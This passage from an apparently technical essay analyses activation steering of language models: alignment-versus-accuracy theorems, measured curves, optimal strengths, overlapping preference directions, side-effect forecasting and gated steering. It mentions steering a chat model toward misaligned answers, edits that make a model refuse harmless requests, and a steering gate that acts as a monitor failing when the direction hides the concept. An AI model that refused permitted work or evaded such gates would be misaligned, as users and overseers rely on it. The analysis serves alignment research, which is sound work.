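- The change has length κλ, so it grows in proportion to the strength λ.
- The change separates aligned from misaligned answers. Along its direction, the word vector of every aligned answer lies at least Δ further than that of any misaligned answer.
- On questions unrelated to the behaviour, the dot products of this direction with the likeliest words are random, with standard deviation σ. The change is therefore as likely to favour a wrong answer as the correct one.

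The alignment theorem uses the assumptions about length and separation. Steering raises the logit of each aligned answer by at least Δκλ more than that of any misaligned answer, so the log-odds of an aligned answer rise by at least Δκλ. In terms of Wolf and colleagues' measure, this gives

alignment ≥ tanh(Δκλ/2 + arctanh B₀)

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. (The published theorem omits the factor of ½, but the proof includes it.) The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends, so the claim that alignment rises linearly holds only when B₀ is not too close to −1.

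The loss is quadratic because random changes to the wrong answers partly cancel. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. Steering raises the logit of one wrong answer by x and lowers the other by x. Their combined weight is then proportional to exp(x) + exp(−x), which is about 2 + x² for small x. The probability of the correct answer falls by 2 points when x = 0.5 and by 8 points when x = 1. Wolf and colleagues recommend small strengths because doubling the strength doubles the gain in alignment but multiplies this loss by four.

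Their helpfulness theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of the correct answer, where P₀ is its value without steering:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) A (1 + s²λ²/2))

Here s is the amount of noise per unit of strength, and A reflects how unevenly the noise divides the wrong answers. Because A is at most ½, the limit can't drop below P₀ until sλ exceeds about 1.4. The theorem is therefore weaker than the argument behind it, and doesn't prove that small strengths cause any loss. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, but point out that it is close to the true value when P₀ is near 1.

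The theorem also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T here is the number of likely answers. With four choices, it holds for half of the questions. In the other half, the random change shifts the correct answer's score either above or below the scores of all the others. At very high strengths the model therefore picks an answer at random, and its average accuracy falls to 25%.

### The measured curves

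Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a base model, towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and steered its chat version the opposite way. They took each direction from 128 contrastive pairs and added it at many layers at once. Alignment followed an S-shaped curve as a function of steering strength in all four cases, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour.

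The theorem predicts the shape of these curves much better than their steepness. When Wolf and colleagues fitted the formula to the curves, they got a Δκ between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements gave 0.1 to 0.4. If B₀ is −0.5 and Δκ is 0.3, the theorem guarantees only that alignment is at least −0.17 at a strength of 2.5. The measured alignment changes faster than this, which is consistent with a lower limit but makes the limit a poor guide to how strongly to steer.

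With the same steering vectors, the probability of the correct answer to exam questions in international law, medical genetics and computer science was highest near zero steering strength and fell in both directions. Programming tests gave a similar curve, and so did exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted values of s were between 0.33 and 0.66. Direct measurements of the noise gave 0.1 to 0.4, and the noise was roughly normally distributed, as expected if steering pushes answers up or down at random.

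Wolf and colleagues describe the loss at a strength of 2.5 as "still not too great", but that depends on the case. If we set A to 1, so that the formula starts from the unsteered probability, an answer with P₀ = 60% falls to 53% at the lowest fitted s and to 39% at the highest. A 21-point drop on exam questions would be a serious loss for most uses.

### The best strength when the direction is wrong

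We can use a linear gain and a quadratic loss to find the best strength. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that each unit of λ adds 20 percentage points of aligned answers, that steering costs 4λ² points of correct answers, and that a point of either is worth the same. The net benefit is

20λ − 4λ²

The net benefit is highest at λ = 2.5, where steering gains 50 points and loses 25. At λ = 5 the loss cancels the gain. If a point of accuracy counted twice as much, the best strength and the net benefit would both be half as large.

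Suppose the estimated direction is at an angle φ to the true one. The gain becomes 20λ cos φ. The loss stays the same if, as Wolf and colleagues assume, it depends only on the length of the push. The best strength is then 2.5 cos φ, and the net benefit is 25 cos²φ. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones: leaving λ at 2.5, and raising it until the gain is back at 50 points.

| Angle φ | Best strength | Net benefit at best strength | Net benefit at λ = 2.5 | Net benefit with the full gain restored |
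|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20° | 2.3 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 45° | 1.8 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.25 | 6 | 0 | −50 |

An error of 20 degrees in the estimated direction hardly matters, and raising λ by 6% to compensate does little damage to other abilities. At 45 degrees, raising λ enough to compensate in full cancels the entire benefit of the edit.

The net benefit shrinks in proportion to cos²φ. The earlier formula for sampling error gives cos²φ as about 1/(1 + T/n), where T is again the ratio of pair-to-pair scatter to signal. With T at 24, a direction from 16 pairs would provide 40% of the possible benefit, one from 150 pairs 86%, and one from 1,000 pairs 98%.

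The assumption that the loss stays the same is reasonable for random errors, but a systematic error can increase it. If θ contains some refusal, for example, a larger push will make the model refuse more harmless requests. Wolf and colleagues' multiple-choice test would mostly fail to detect this, because it compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. They also ran a version with full answers.

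### Why the best strength may rise

The linear gain is an approximation. In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, as in the alignment theorem, and rose roughly linearly only for strengths between −1 and 1.

This can reverse the advice to steer less when the direction is poor. In the earlier persona example, the log-odds start at −4 and each unit of λ adds 2. With the same illustrative loss of 4λ², a perfect direction has a best strength of about 2.9 and a net benefit of 50 points. At 45 degrees, each unit adds only 1.4, and the best strength rises to about 3.5 because a smaller push would leave the model on the flat part of the curve. The net benefit falls to 21 points. At 60 degrees, no strength gives a net benefit of more than about a quarter of a point. When a behaviour starts out rare, a poor direction can eliminate nearly all of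 the benefit, while a quarter of it would remain in the linear version.

Very large steering strengths don't work either. Bigelow and colleagues tried strengths up to 10 in both directions, but their formula described the results only up to about 3 for the dark-triad personas and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond a threshold that varied by persona, the answers moved back towards 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question. This happened even when the prompt contained many examples of the persona's answers.

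That is a problem for Wolf and colleagues' claim that a large enough push guarantees an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. With their directly measured Δκ of about 0.3, the proof requires a strength of about 20 to raise alignment from −0.9 to 0.9. But they assume that the final-layer change is proportional to λ only for small strengths, and they observed this only there. I would therefore treat the guarantee as a property of the simplified model, not something a developer could rely on.

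### Trading humour against harmlessness

How much harm an edit does also depends on how the intended concept relates to others that people care about. Adila and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, along two preferences at once. They chose pairs from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and gave the two directions weights of α and 1 − α, with α between 0.1 and 0.9. Here α is a steering weight, not a concept coefficient. Separate reward models then scored the answers to 300 prompts for each preference.

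Humour could be traded against either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the scores closely followed the weights. But changing the weights had little effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Adila and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the two preferences, and report that the cosine similarities of their directions support this.

Overlap between two directions limits how much control a researcher gets by changing their weights. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, a push along them with weights α and 1 − α changes the reading along the first by α + (1 − α)c. When c is 0, moving α from 0.1 to 0.9 raises this change from 0.1 to 0.9. When c is 0.8, it rises only from 0.82 to 0.98, so the researcher has a fifth as much control. Overlap should limit AlignEZ's edit in a similar way, although that edit is not a constant push.

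This result conflicts with the assumption behind Adila and colleagues' theorems that all helpful and harmful concepts are perpendicular. The true directions may still be perpendicular. The two estimates may share an error because the model wrote the training pairs itself, and a good assistant's answers are usually both helpful and harmless. The reward models could also contribute to the result if they give high scores to the same answers. Telling these explanations apart would require answers that have one quality without the other.

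Positive overlap isn't always harmful. When Adila and colleagues combined the directions for all three preferences, the base model outscored a version trained on human feedback and prompted for the same qualities. Overlap is a problem when someone wants more of one quality without the other, for example when they want a model to refuse dangerous requests without becoming cautious in general.

### Forecasting side effects

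Steering can change more than exam accuracy. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured its effects on 67 behaviours, from coding habits to safety, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed the intended behaviour. They then steered along each direction on 96 prompts of six kinds, at five strengths chosen to avoid degrading the text. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

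Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. In this pattern, steering tended to make answers more elaborate or more terse, which changed many behaviours together.

This is hard to reconcile with Wolf and colleagues' assumption that an edit acts as random noise on everything else. The assumption may still hold for factual questions, where a longer or shorter style needn't favour any particular answer. But the side effects on style and conduct have a consistent direction, and they grew roughly in proportion to λ, with only slight curvature. Reducing the strength therefore reduces the side effect no faster than it reduces the gain. If the side effect subtracted another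 5λ from the net benefit in the illustrative trade-off, the best strength would fall from 2.5 to 1.9 and the net benefit from 25 to 14.

Researchers often check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering directions. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that a pair of directions has a single cosine similarity, but the side effect depends on which of the two is used to steer. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

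Steering two linear concepts can affect each other's readings with opposite signs, because the direction that changes a behaviour can differ from the one that detects it. Suppose steering behaviour A adds (1, 0) to the activation and steering B adds (0.5, 1), while the readings for A and B use the weights (1, −0.8) and (0.3, 1). Steering A raises the reading for B by 0.3, but steering B lowers the reading for A by 0.3 (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3). Steering either behaviour still raises its own reading.

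Ong and colleagues' forecasting method uses the same distinction. They used at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model to train a linear probe for each behaviour and a linear map from the steered layer to one four or five layers later. To forecast a side effect, they pass the steering direction through the map and take the dot product of the result with the probe. Measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

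For the strongest tenth of its forecasts, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that a probe could recognise well. Ranking behaviours by how easily they changed under other steering vectors predicted which effects would be largest better than the method did, but that ranking requires measured side effects.

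Such forecasts could help developers decide which behaviours to test, but they can't replace the tests, because at least a fifth of the strongest forecasts had the wrong sign. The scores are also uncertain. Scores from a second language model largely matched those from the first, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Steering only some inputs

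Much of the loss in other abilities comes from steering inputs that don't need it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* makes this objection to methods that treat every input as if it showed the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one remedy, conditional activation steering, which computes a second vector to represent when the edit should apply. It adds the steering vector only if the activation's cosine similarity with this second vector exceeds a threshold. For safety tasks, Adila and colleagues subtract a component only if the activation points towards the harmful end.

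In the linear illustration, suppose such a gate opens for 80% of the inputs that need steering and 10% of those that don't. At λ = 2.5, the gain falls from 50 points to 40, but the loss on unrelated questions falls from 25 to 2.5, so the net benefit rises from 25 points to 37.5. But the gate doesn't reduce the loss on inputs that open it. A harmless medical question that resembles a dangerous request would still be steered at full strength.

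A gate is also a monitor with a threshold, so it has a monitor's weaknesses. If the gate uses the same θ as the edit, an error that hides the concept, such as the earlier 20-degree tilt, also keeps the gate closed. Estimating the condition vector separately makes the gate and the edit less likely to fail together.

Other methods adapt the edit itself to each input. *GAPS* (2026) changes each entry of the activation only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) changes selected entries in proportion to their current values instead of adding a constant. *IDEEA* (2026) estimates several directions from clusters of training activations and chooses one for each input. To preserve the original meaning, one version chooses the direction that changes the activation least in directions perpendicular to it.

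Choosing among several directions could help when no single one works for every input, but each direction is then estimated from fewer examples. If T is 24 overall and within each cluster, splitting 150 pairs equally into five clusters lowers the expected cosine with the long-run direction from 0.93 to 0.75. To restore the original accuracy, the pairs within each cluster would have to agree well enough to lower T to about 5.

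To test whether an adaptive edit harms other abilities less than other methods do, researchers should set each method to produce the same gain in the intended behaviour and then compare the losses. Otherwise, a gate that rarely opens will seem less harmful simply because it changes little. The test should also include harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, since a gate is most likely to open by mistake on those.
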